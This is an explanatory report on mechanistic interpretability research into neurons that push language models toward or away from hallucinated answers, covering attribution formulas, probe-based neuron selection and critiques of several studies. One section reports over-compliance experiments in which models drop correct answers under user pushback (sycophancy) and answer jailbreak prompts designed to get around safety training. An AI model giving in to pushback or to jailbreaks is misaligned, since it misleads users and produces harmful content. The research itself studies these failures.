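# Amplifier and suppressor neurons in language model hallucination

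## What it means for a neuron to promote or suppress a false answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes is fluent and plausible but wrong, which researchers call hallucination. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, use the term in its usual broad sense, which covers both factually inaccurate answers and answers that the available evidence does not support. Citations are a familiar example. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine models to list references on computer science topics from memory. When asked for fifteen references at once, no model got the author names right more than 14% of the time.

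Just before a language model gives a false answer, it has a score for that answer and for every alternative. Many neurons affect these scores. An amplifier is a neuron that raises the false answer's score relative to the alternatives, and a suppressor is one that lowers it. These terms are not standard, and published studies use several overlapping names, some of them for components that are not neurons. Telling them apart requires some detail about how a model computes the scores.

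### From a neuron to a token's score

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard picture, in which a model works largely by addition. Each input token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments). Each layer then adds more vectors to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

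Attention heads and feedforward blocks, also known as MLP layers, do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, while feedforward blocks work on one position at a time. Each feedforward block contains thousands of hidden units, which are the neurons. An attention head is not a neuron, and neither is a feature, which is a direction in activation space that may spread over many neurons.

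A neuron first compares the residual stream with its input weights and turns the result into a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its output vector by that number and adds the product to the stream. The output vector is fixed after training, so only the activation changes from one input to the next.

After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The logit is the dot product of the finished sum and the token's unembedding vector. To compute it, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The logit is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum.

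Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with one term for every component. For a single neuron the term is:

contribution to the logit of token *t* = *a* × (**w** · **u***ₜ*)

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, **w** its output vector and **u***ₜ* the unembedding vector of the token. Ferrando and colleagues call this quantity direct logit attribution. Its sign depends on both the activation and the dot product of the two vectors. Suppose a neuron's output vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the unembedding vector for "Sydney". At an activation of 2, the neuron adds 0.8 to Sydney's logit, and at an activation of −2, it subtracts 0.8. If the dot product is −0.4 instead, a negative activation promotes Sydney and a positive one suppresses it.

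Whether a neuron's output weights show which way it pushes an answer depends on the type of neuron. In GPT-2, the activation function never returns anything below about −0.17, so any strong push comes from a positive activation, and the output vector almost entirely determines its direction. Llama, Gemma and many other newer model families use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two separate readings of the residual stream. One reading passes through a function that keeps it from going far below zero, while the other can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can therefore add its output vector to the stream in one context and subtract it in another. Inferring a gated neuron's role from its output weights alone may get the direction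 backwards.

The formula also assumes a constant scaling factor in the normalisation step, where the model rescales the whole stream to a standard size between the last layer and the unembedding. This assumption does little harm for most neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, calculated neurons' effects with the factor fixed and with it free to change, and found no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The difference was large for six others, which they call entropy neurons. The output vectors of these neurons lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so the formula gives them almost no effect. But they make the stream longer, so the normalisation step divides by a bigger number, the logits move closer together, and the model becomes less confident in whichever token it was about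 to output.

Neurons in earlier layers can affect the answer even more indirectly, because every later layer computes its additions from the stream they have altered. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that can nearly switch off an attention head in a later layer by steering its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where there is almost nothing to fetch. Such a neuron could affect an answer considerably without itself adding anything to that answer's logit. A component's direct effect, which is what it itself adds to the output, can therefore differ from its total effect, which is how the output changes once everything downstream has reacted.

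### A role is relative to a score

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a neuron raises Sydney's logit by 0.8, we can't tell whether it made Sydney more likely relative to the rival answers without knowing how it changed their logits.

A difference between two answers avoids the problem. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, use what they call the hallucination advantage:

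hallucination advantage = log *p*(false answer) − log *p*(true answer)

A positive hallucination advantage means that the model favours the false answer. If both answers are single tokens, the softmax total cancels in the subtraction, and the hallucination advantage is the false answer's logit minus the true one's. A neuron's direct contribution to it is then *a* × **w** · (**u**_false − **u**_true). Longer answers are more complicated because the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Jiang and colleagues used only single-token answers.

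An amplifier is a component that raises the hallucination advantage on the inputs tested, and a suppressor is one that lowers it. Measuring either effect requires choosing what replaces the component's activation when it is removed, and this choice can change the result. The replacement could be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on some other input. For example, a neuron that adds 0.7 to the hallucination advantage on every question in a test set is an amplifier when measured against zero but has no effect when measured against its own average.

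Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model's logit for Sydney is 1.0 higher than its logit for Canberra. This makes Sydney about 2.7 times as probable (*e* to the power of 1.0). Measured against an activation of zero, and assuming no other component reacts when a neuron is removed, neurons A, B and C contribute as follows:

| Neuron | Effect on Sydney's logit | Effect on Canberra's logit | Effect on the difference | Difference without the neuron |
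|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Neuron A is an amplifier, even though it also raises Canberra's logit a little. Neuron B is a suppressor, and without it Sydney would be about 4.5 times as probable as Canberra. Neuron C is neither, because it lowers both cities' logits by the same amount and leaves their relative probability unchanged. It lowers Sydney's logit almost as much as B does, so a researcher who tracked only that logit would put B and C in the same group.

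Classifying a neuron as an amplifier or suppressor doesn't show whether it decides the outcome. Removing A shrinks Sydney's lead to 0.3, so the answer is still Sydney. Changing it to Canberra would take a further change, such as also doubling B, which brings the difference to −0.2. The definition also doesn't distinguish between holding back the false answer and supporting the true one. A neuron that added 0.5 to Canberra and left Sydney unchanged would score the same as B.

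*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case similar to neuron C. It tested an earlier method that selects neurons by their effect on the probability of the correct answer, measured over the whole vocabulary. Suppressing the selected neurons made the correct option less probable, as intended, but in 272 of 300 multiple-choice questions it also made all three wrong options less probable. The experiment targeted correct answers rather than false ones, but the same point applies to neuron C, because a drop in one option's score is not evidence that a neuron affects the options differently.

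Entropy neurons are another complication, because they do change the difference. Suppose one doubles the divisor in the normalisation step. Sydney's lead then falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so the neuron counts as a suppressor. On a question where the model favours the true answer by 1.0, the same doubling moves the hallucination advantage from −1.0 to −0.5, so the neuron counts as an amplifier. The higher-scoring answer stays the same in both cases. Stolfo and colleagues report a matching pattern in real models, where neurons that lower confidence improve performance when the model is wrong and worsen it when the model is right. A neuron can therefore count as an amplifier or suppressor merely because it lowers confidence in general, and a test set made up only of questions the model gets wrong would not reveal this.

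### Three contests that a false answer can win

So far, the false answer has competed only with the true one. That fits questions whose answers the model could plausibly have learned in training, but hallucination also happens when the false answer competes with something else.

Instead of giving a false answer, a model can abstain by declining to answer or stating that it does not know. Gao and colleagues include questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". These questions have no true answer, so the hallucination advantage defined above has no second term. The relevant score is the log-probability of the false answer minus that of abstaining. This is harder to measure because a model can decline in many different wordings, so experimenters often count refusals and confident answers instead.

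In other cases, the question contains a falsehood and the input contains the evidence against it. Jiang and colleagues study models that take images as well as text. They show the model a picture and ask a question that presupposes an object the picture does not contain. The score has the same form as before, with the answer that follows the premise in place of the false answer and the answer that fits the image in place of the true one. The model does not need to have learned the fact, because the picture supplies it. It fails by following the wording of the question instead of the picture.

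A component's role can change from one contest to another. Suppose the token that would begin an admission of ignorance has a logit 0.3 below Sydney's, and neuron C does not affect that token. Without C, Sydney's lead over abstention would be 0.8, so C is a suppressor in the contest between the false answer and abstention. It has no role in the contest between Sydney and Canberra because it lowers both logits equally. A neuron like this makes the model more likely to decline whether or not it has the right answer, which is useful on questions about imaginary medicines but unhelpful on questions about capitals. By contrast, the neuron that only supports Canberra suppresses the false answer relative to the true one but does not change Sydney's lead over abstention.

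Whether a component amplifies or suppresses false answers can depend on whether the prompt or the model's memory is correct. Gao and colleagues also test models on misleading context, such as a passage with counterfactual claims about Marie Curie. The prompt is wrong there and the model's memory may well be right, so any component that makes answers follow the prompt more closely would be an amplifier. The same component becomes a suppressor when the passage is accurate and the model's memory of the subject is faulty.

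Experiments on ordinary language tasks show that real neurons can behave in this way. In LLaMA 2-7B, Li and colleagues selected one set of neurons that affected commonsense questions and another that affected judging the sentiment of a sentence. Adjusting the commonsense set to improve performance raised the number of commonsense questions the model answered reliably by 28%, but cut the number of sentiment questions it answered reliably by 18%. Adjusting the sentiment set raised sentiment by 30% and cut commonsense by 6%. The experiments compared different tasks rather than different contests over a false answer, so they make role changes in hallucination likely but do not prove them.

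Gao and colleagues' results suggest more overlap. Scaling up a single group of neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises and to follow misleading passages. Some groups may therefore act in much the same direction across several contests, but experiments need to establish this for each group and each contest.

### Names in the literature

The published terms differ in the kind of component they describe and, more importantly, in what earns a component its label.

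| Term | Source | Component | What earns the label | Relation to amplifier and suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Neurons | Gao and colleagues | Neurons | They help a simple classifier predict hallucination | None until an intervention shows a direction |
| FH-neurons | Chen and colleagues | Neurons | They predict errors in one field of a citation, such as the authors | Amplifiers as a group, on the evidence of a later intervention |
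| Good and bad neurons | Li and colleagues | Neurons | They raise or lower the correct option's probability among four options | Good is close to suppressor, bad to amplifier |
| Driving and resisting heads | Jiang and colleagues | Attention heads | The sign of their average effect on the hallucination advantage | The same definitions, applied to heads |
| Prediction and suppression neurons | Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons | Their output vectors raise or lower a coherent class of tokens | None, since truth plays no part |

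The closest match in the table concerns attention heads, not neurons. Jiang and colleagues add that they use their labels only to describe what a head does in the conflict they tested, without assuming anything about what information the head processes. The same caution applies to the terms "amplifier" and "suppressor" in general.

"Suppression neuron" is the term most likely to mislead. One example from Gurnee and colleagues is a neuron that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket. Such a neuron would count as a suppressor in this report's sense only on questions where the false answer belonged to its class of tokens and the true answer did not.

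The H-Neurons were identified using a measure called CETT, which divides the size of a neuron's addition to the stream by the size of the whole block's output. CETT ignores the activation's sign and doesn't use the unembedding vectors, so neurons A and B could receive identical values even if one raises Sydney's score and the other lowers it. A neuron that reliably grows more active before a false answer might be causing the error, resisting it, or only responding to the same difficulty in the question.

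Results conflict on whether such a predictor also affects the answer. Chen and colleagues found that amplifying their citation neurons increased errors and suppressing them reduced errors. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that setting the H-neurons to zero in three models changed the hallucination rate by only 0.0019, well within chance. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) finds that the selected neurons affect accuracy as a group, but concludes that they are representatives of larger correlated clusters. If so, other neurons could have served equally well, and "amplifier" would describe what a group does without identifying a single location for hallucination in the network.

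### The immune analogy

Li and colleagues borrow the idea of functional antagonism from biology, as in the brain's motor circuits, where one pathway facilitates a movement and another inhibits it. Antagonism requires only that two groups push in opposite directions. Comparing suppressors to an immune system that detects and contains falsehoods goes well beyond the definition of a suppressor. An immune system has to recognise what it attacks and mostly leave the body's own cells alone, so suppressors that worked this way would have to respond to something that separates false answers from true ones.

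Neuron B in the example meets the definition of a suppressor without meeting that condition. It lowers Sydney's score by 0.6 when Sydney is wrong, but it might do so because the network holds some trace of the correct answer, because B lowers any answer that is far ahead, or because B always lowers the names of large cities. Asking the model which Australian city hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics would begin to separate these explanations. Sydney is the right answer to that question, so if B still lowers its score by 0.6, B is not detecting falsehood.

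## Finding candidate neurons with a probe

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 348,160 neurons. Switching each one off in turn and rerunning thousands of questions would take a lot of computing, so researchers often narrow them down first with a simple classifier called a probe. They record the neurons' activity while the model answers questions, then train the probe to tell from that activity whether an answer is false. The neurons that the probe relies on become the candidates. Gao and colleagues found the H-Neurons this way in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, and several later studies follow their procedure.

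### Collecting reliable errors

Gao and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a single wrong answer may be due to chance. The researchers therefore had the model answer each question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Refusals such as "I don't know" did not count as wrong answers. This gave them 1,000 consistently right examples and 1,000 consistently wrong ones.

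This filter gives clean labels, but it also means the right and wrong answers come from different questions. The questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could therefore separate the two groups without affecting whether the model errs. The discarded questions, which the model answered correctly between one and nine times, would have allowed a comparison of true and false answers to the same question. True and false answers are also most closely matched on these questions, so a neuron with a modest effect is most likely to change the outcome there.

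Most words in a response make no factual claim. In "The answer is Sydney", only "Sydney" does. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark the tokens that state the answer so that they could measure the neurons at those tokens separately from the other tokens.

### Measuring a neuron's contribution

A high activation does not guarantee a large effect, because a neuron with a short output vector adds little to the residual stream however active it is. CETT takes both into account:

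CETT = ‖*a* **w**‖ / ‖**h**‖ = |*a*| × ‖**w**‖ / ‖**h**‖

As before, *a* is the neuron's activation and **w** is its output vector. The vector **h** is the output of the whole feedforward block, and double bars mean length. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1.5, and the block's output has length 60, the neuron's CETT is (2 × 1.5)/60, or 0.05.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *ReLU² Wins* while studying how many neurons a model could skip to reduce computation. They added up all the neuron output vectors shorter than a threshold and divided the length of that sum by the length of the block's full output. They named this ratio "cumulative errors of tail truncation" (CETT), though some later papers expand the acronym differently for much the same measure. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping the weakest 70% of neurons gave a CETT of about 0.2 and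 lowered performance on standard benchmarks by only about 1%.

Direction hardly matters for that purpose, because a neuron with almost no output has almost no effect in any direction. Gao and colleagues apply the ratio to one neuron at a time and describe it as a measure of "causal efficacy". That is a much more demanding use, because a neuron's effect on an answer depends on both the direction and the length of its output vector.

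For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. This gave two lists of numbers per response, each with one entry per neuron.

### Selecting neurons by regression

The probe had to distinguish lists from the answer tokens of false responses, labeled 1, from all other lists, labeled 0. Including the answer tokens of true responses among the zeros makes the probe less likely to select neurons that become active for any factual claim. Including the remaining tokens makes it less likely to select neurons active throughout a response.

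The latest version of the paper contradicts itself about the labels. The text assigns them as described above, but the printed equation gives 1 to the answer tokens of faithful responses and 0 to those of hallucinated ones. The same part of the methods also opens by describing a search for neurons that are more active on faithful outputs. If the equation were right, the H-Neurons would indicate faithful responses rather than hallucinated ones.

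This is almost certainly a slip, because the paper defines the probe's output as the probability of hallucination and justifies using positively weighted neurons by their positive correlation with hallucinatory responses. An open-source reimplementation described in hprobes' *How It Works* also labels wrong answers 1. But a programmer who followed only the equation would select neurons for the opposite property.

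The probe is a logistic regression:

Pr(false answer) = σ(θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + … + θ_D *x*_D)

Here *x*₁ is the first neuron's average CETT, θ₁ is its weight in the probe, and so on for all *D* neurons. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training fits the weights to the labels while keeping down an L1 penalty, λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_D|). A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty, so most neurons end up with a weight of zero. Raising λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights.

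Gao and colleagues selected the neurons with positive weights and called them H-Neurons. A larger contribution from one of these neurons shifts the probe's output further toward "false" if the other neurons' contributions stay the same. The later experiments did not include neurons with negative weights, which the probe uses as evidence that an answer is true.

To set λ, the researchers tried a range of values and chose the one with the highest sum of two scores: the probe's accuracy on examples it had not seen, and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the second score to avoid picking neurons that the model needs for other work. Because this procedure already favours groups of neurons whose suppression leaves TriviaQA performance high, good performance on TriviaQA after suppression is not independent evidence that the selected neurons cause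 errors.

### How well the selected neurons predict errors

Gao and colleagues tested the probe on one response per question, giving it only the answer tokens, and compared it with a probe trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Besides TriviaQA, they used NQ-Open (general questions based on Wikipedia), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist, their own set of questions about invented things. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the four sets, with the random-neuron probe's accuracy in brackets.

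| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
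| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

In Gemma-3-4B, ten in 100,000 comes to about 35 neurons. On TriviaQA, the probe was 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate with the H-Neurons than with the random neurons in every model. On BioASQ the margin was 7 to 17 points, even though the probe had trained only on general knowledge, so the activity that accompanies errors in the two fields must have something in common. Still, the Mistral-7B probe misclassified more than one in five TriviaQA answers.

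Results on invented things are much less consistent. Gao and colleagues write that the H-Neurons outperform random neurons across all models and settings, but in Llama-3.1-8B the H-Neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons scored 50.6%. In Mistral-7B, the H-Neurons scored 91.1%, but random neurons reached 80.9%, so most of that performance didn't depend on selecting particular neurons. The task also differs from TriviaQA because the alternative to a false answer is abstention, not a true answer. A probe could do well by distinguishing confident answers from refusals, without being able to distinguish false answers from true ones.

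A small random group is also a fairly weak baseline. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on medical question answering and found that selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in groups of fewer than about 50. With around 300 neurons, random groups did about as well. Beating a small random group shows that the selected neurons are individually informative, but many other neurons may carry the same information.

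### Scaling the neurons up and down

To test whether the H-Neurons affect a model's behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged and 3 triples their activations. Each neuron contributes only a tiny part of its block's output, so scaling its activation scales its CETT by nearly the same factor. Scaling within this range never reverses the direction of a neuron's output. Tripling the activations triples both an amplifier's direct push towards the false answer and a suppressor's direct push against it.

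Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment on ordinary factual errors. They wanted to test a broader idea, that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, which they define as a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truthfulness, safety or integrity. A model that invents an answer is, on this view, giving the user the answer that the question seems to demand. They used four benchmarks:

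- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats. The model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
- FaithEval supplies a passage with fabricated information. The model complies if it follows the passage and not what it learned in training.
- The sycophancy test challenges the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
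- The jailbreak test combines 390 harmful requests with prompts designed to get around safety training. The model complies if its response provides harmful information.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones, so the larger models were somewhat less sensitive. On FalseQA and the jailbreak test, some models became less compliant at intermediate factors before the rise resumed. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy increased and then declined at higher factors. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's internal states outside their range during training. This is plausible, but it makes results at high factors a less reliable guide to what the neurons do at their normal strength.

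More importantly, Gao and colleagues describe no random-neuron control for scaling, although they compared H-Neurons with random neurons when testing prediction. Tripling the activations of another small group of equally active neurons might also make a model less careful about false premises or harmful requests. The experiment therefore shows that scaling H-Neurons changes compliance, but not how much the effect depends on choosing those neurons.

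If the over-compliance account is right, the H-Neurons favour answering over abstaining. As a group, they would then amplify false answers relative to admissions of ignorance. We could infer very little from this about whether they favour Sydney over Canberra as Australia's capital, because naming either city complies with the request. Only one result bears more directly on factual questions, and it is evidence against the neurons being amplifiers of false answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* kept neurons with negative as well as positive weights. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's TriviaQA accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas removing amplifiers of false answers should have raised it.

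Gao and colleagues conclude that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination effectively, and that any method would have to reduce it without making the model less helpful.

### Evidence that the neurons form early

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, and further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. If the H-Neurons appeared only in the second stage, developers might be able to prevent them by changing how they teach models to be helpful.

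Gao and colleagues tested the probes they had trained on the finished models, unchanged, on the corresponding base models. The second stage of training shifts the typical size of activations, so a fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" would be unreliable. They therefore measured AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes did better than guessing in all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and their AUROC exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA in the two Mistral models.

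They also compared the neurons' weights before and after the second stage, ranking every neuron by how much its weights had changed in direction, from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest. The H-Neurons in Mistral-Small had an average rank of about 0.97, so they had hardly changed compared with the rest. The tendency was real but much weaker in the Gemma and Llama models, where the averages were above 0.58, against the 0.5 expected of a random group. The comparison covers each neuron's output vector and one of its two sets of input weights, but not the gate weights, which also help determine the activation in these models.

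Together, the two results are good evidence that the neurons already carry information about errors after pre-training. Gao and colleagues also link the neurons' origin to the pre-training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the resulting statement is true. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. They also do not show that the neurons promote over-compliance in base models, because the scaling experiments established that role only in finished models. The second stage of training also changes other parts of the network, so the same neuron output could have a different effect afterwards.

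### Why a good predictor may not be an amplifier

CETT cannot distinguish amplifiers from suppressors because it measures the size of a neuron's output but not its direction. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* prints a version of the formula without the absolute value, which would keep the activation's sign. The sign would still not reveal the neuron's role, because the length of an output vector does not show which tokens it makes more likely.

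A positive weight in the probe therefore means that a neuron's output tends to be larger when the answer is false, whether that output promotes or suppresses hallucination. This is a problem for the immune analogy. A suppressor that detected false answers would be most active when the model was about to give one, so its CETT would be higher on false answers than on true ones. The probe could then give it a positive weight, and it would be counted as an H-Neuron. Similarly, a high white blood cell count can be a sign of infection, but removing the white blood cells would make the infection worse.

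A suppressor's weight also depends on how often it succeeds. In each of the 1,000 wrong examples, the model gave the false answer all ten times, despite any suppressors opposing it. If a suppressor usually prevents the error when it is strongly active, its highest activations will occur mostly on questions that the model gets right, and the probe may give it a negative weight. If stronger amplifiers usually outweigh it, its highest activations will occur on questions that the model gets wrong, and its weight may be positive, even though it still pushes against the false answer. An amplifier that is equally active on every question is useless to the probe and gets no weight, however much it helps false answers.

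Scaling a whole group doesn't solve the problem. Suppose neurons A and B from the earlier example are both H-Neurons. A adds 0.7 to Sydney's lead over Canberra and B subtracts 0.5. Switching both off lowers the lead from 1.0 to 0.8, and tripling both raises it to 1.4. The pair behaves like an amplifier at every setting, even though B is a suppressor. To classify B correctly, a researcher would have to change it on its own or estimate its individual effect on the lead, for example with integrated gradients.

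Experiments also suggest that predicting hallucination well does not guarantee being able to control it. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to change how four models answered medical questions by intervening on the neurons with the highest CETT scores. Their probes detected hallucination reasonably well, with AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. But across 16 combinations of model and dataset, intervening on those neurons did not work meaningfully better than intervening on random ones.

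### Signed weights and the H-Node method

*Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that keeps the signs. The method is based on noise cancellation in signal processing, which estimates the interference in a signal and subtracts it. It treats the residual stream as the signal and hallucination as the interference.

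The probe used by Yocam and colleagues reads the residual stream itself at the last token, one layer at a time. Its L2 penalty, which depends on the squares of the weights, tends to spread weight over many inputs instead of reducing most weights to zero. The best layer was near the middle of the network in each of three models, with an AUROC of 0.75 in OPT-125M and 0.90 in LLaMA 3-8B. They call the 50 inputs with the highest positive weights H-Nodes, and those with strongly negative weights "anti-hallucination neurons". Each member of either group is one of the numbers in the residual stream (4,096 of them in LLaMA 3-8B), not a neuron in the sense used here, and every earlier layer can add to it.

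A probe's weights describe how the probe combines its inputs to make a prediction. The model's later layers process the same residual stream with their own weights, which play no part in training the probe. Changing an input with a positive probe weight will change the probe's prediction but may not change the model's answer. A neuron labelled an "H-Node" or "anti-hallucination neuron" because of its probe weight is therefore not necessarily an amplifier or suppressor.

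A weight's sign may not even match the input's correlation with falsehood. Suppose one number in the stream is the sum of a falsehood signal and a topic signal, while another contains only the topic signal. The best way to recover the falsehood signal is to subtract the second number from the first, so the second gets a negative weight and looks like an anti-hallucination neuron, although on its own it is unrelated to falsehood. Raising it inside the model would change what the model represents about the topic. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large difference in activity. In LLaMA 3-8B, the H-Node with the largest weight was on average only 0.004 higher on hallucinated examples than on truthful ones, while the H-Node ranked fourth was 0.080 higher.

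Yocam and colleagues subtract part of an H-Node's value whenever it exceeds the 80th percentile of that H-Node's values on truthful examples. They judge the result mainly by selectivity, which they define as the fall in the probe's confidence that an example is hallucinated, measured on hallucinated examples, divided by the change on truthful ones. In LLaMA 3-8B, the probe's average confidence fell from 0.770 to 0.752 on hallucinated examples and from 0.149 to 0.146 on truthful ones, a selectivity of 5.94. They say this confirms that the H-Nodes are more than correlates of hallucination. The argument is circular, because lowering the inputs with the highest positive weights necessarily lowers the probe's score.

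There is much less evidence from the models' outputs. Five versions of the method edit the activations after the model has finished computing, so they cannot affect its answer, and all five left classification accuracy unchanged. A sixth version edits the stream while the model is generating text. Yocam and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. LLaMA 3-8B's score on choosing the correct answer rose from 29% to 33%, while the two smaller models each lost one point. A net gain of four questions could easily be chance. The sixth version only lowers H-Nodes, and the one version that raises the anti-hallucination group is among the five that cannot affect the answer. Yocam and colleagues therefore never tested whether that group makes false answers less likely.

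## Ranking neurons by the direction of their effect

To learn whether a neuron amplifies or suppresses hallucination, researchers can start with a score for the model's answer, such as the hallucination advantage, instead of the neuron's activity. They estimate how much each neuron raises or lowers the score, then sort the neurons by these signed estimates. This puts candidate amplifiers at one end of the list and candidate suppressors at the other.

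### Three signed estimates

The simplest is direct logit attribution, which uses the formula given earlier for a neuron's direct contribution to the hallucination advantage:

*a* × **w** · (**u**_false − **u**_true)

Neuron A's +0.7 in the Sydney example could come from multiplying an activation of 2 by a dot product of 0.35. A single run of the model provides every neuron's activation, so scoring all of them takes little extra computing.

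This score covers only a neuron's direct effect on the next token's logits, which the model computes from the residual stream at the last position. A neuron that responds to the word "Australia" in the middle of the question therefore scores zero, even if an attention head later carries its output to that position and the answer depends on it.

Multiplying an activation difference by a gradient includes such indirect effects:

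(*a* − *a*₀) × ∂*h*/∂*a*

Here *h* is the hallucination advantage, and *a*₀ is a comparison activation, either zero or the neuron's activation on another prompt. The gradient ∂*h*/∂*a* is the rate at which *h* changes when the activation changes slightly, including the effects of any downstream changes. If later neurons partly counteract A, each extra unit of its activation might raise Sydney's lead by 0.25 instead of 0.35. A would then score 2 × 0.25, or +0.5, compared with zero. If the comparison is another prompt and A is equally active on both, it scores zero however strongly it affects the answer. This method also takes little compute, because one backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train models, gives the gradients for all neurons at once.

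But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and removing a neuron is often a large change. Suppose A's effect levels off, so that raising its activation from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to Sydney's lead and raising it from 1 to 2 adds nothing. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so A's score is also zero, even though switching A off would reduce Sydney's lead by 0.5.

Integrated gradients avoids this error by measuring the gradient at *m* evenly spaced points between *a*₀ and *a* and using the average:

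(*a* − *a*₀) × (1/*m*) × Σₖ ∂*h*/∂*a*, measured at *a*₀ + (*k*/*m*)(*a* − *a*₀) for *k* = 1 to *m*

In the example, the gradient is 0.5 for half of the path and zero for the other half, so the average is 0.25 and A gets the correct score of 0.5. If only one neuron's activation changes along the path and the steps are small enough, the result equals the change from replacing that activation with *a*₀, but making the replacement directly would be quicker. Integrated gradients saves computation only when many neurons change together, because each backward pass then gives a gradient for all of them. Each score is then a share of the joint change, which can differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

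In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that integrated gradients can also be noisy in deep models. They instead use RelP, which treats several parts of the network as constants when computing the gradient, including the divisor in the normalisation step and the weights that determine how much an attention head takes from each position. This makes the calculation closer to linear, so the gradient at one point better predicts the effect of a large change. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and gave better results in almost all of their comparisons.

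Entropy neurons act by changing the divisor, and some GPT-2 neurons act by switching off an attention head. Because RelP treats the divisor and attention weights as constants, it gives neurons no credit for either effect, so its ranking could miss a suppressor that works in one of these ways.

### How NeuronLLM selects good and bad neurons

Li and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the good and bad neurons described earlier. Their method, NeuronLLM, works on questions with four answer options. They tested it on LLaMA 2-7B, LLaMA 2-13B and Baichuan 2-7B with four tasks: classifying names (as people or organisations, for example), dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

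They first made three versions of each question, each with the options in a different order. A neuron that merely pushes the model towards the letter B looks helpful when B is right and harmful when B is wrong, so adding its scores across the versions cancels some of its apparent effect.

The score they tried to explain was the probability of the right option among the four:

*p*(right) = exp(*z*_right) / [exp(*z*_A) + exp(*z*_B) + exp(*z*_C) + exp(*z*_D)]

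Each *z* is the logit of an option's letter. If a neuron lowers all four logits equally, the way neuron C lowers the logits of both cities, this score does not change. The earlier whole-vocabulary method lowered all four options together on 272 of 300 questions. On the same questions, silencing NeuronLLM's good neurons did so 81 times, and silencing them while also exciting its bad neurons did so 47 times.

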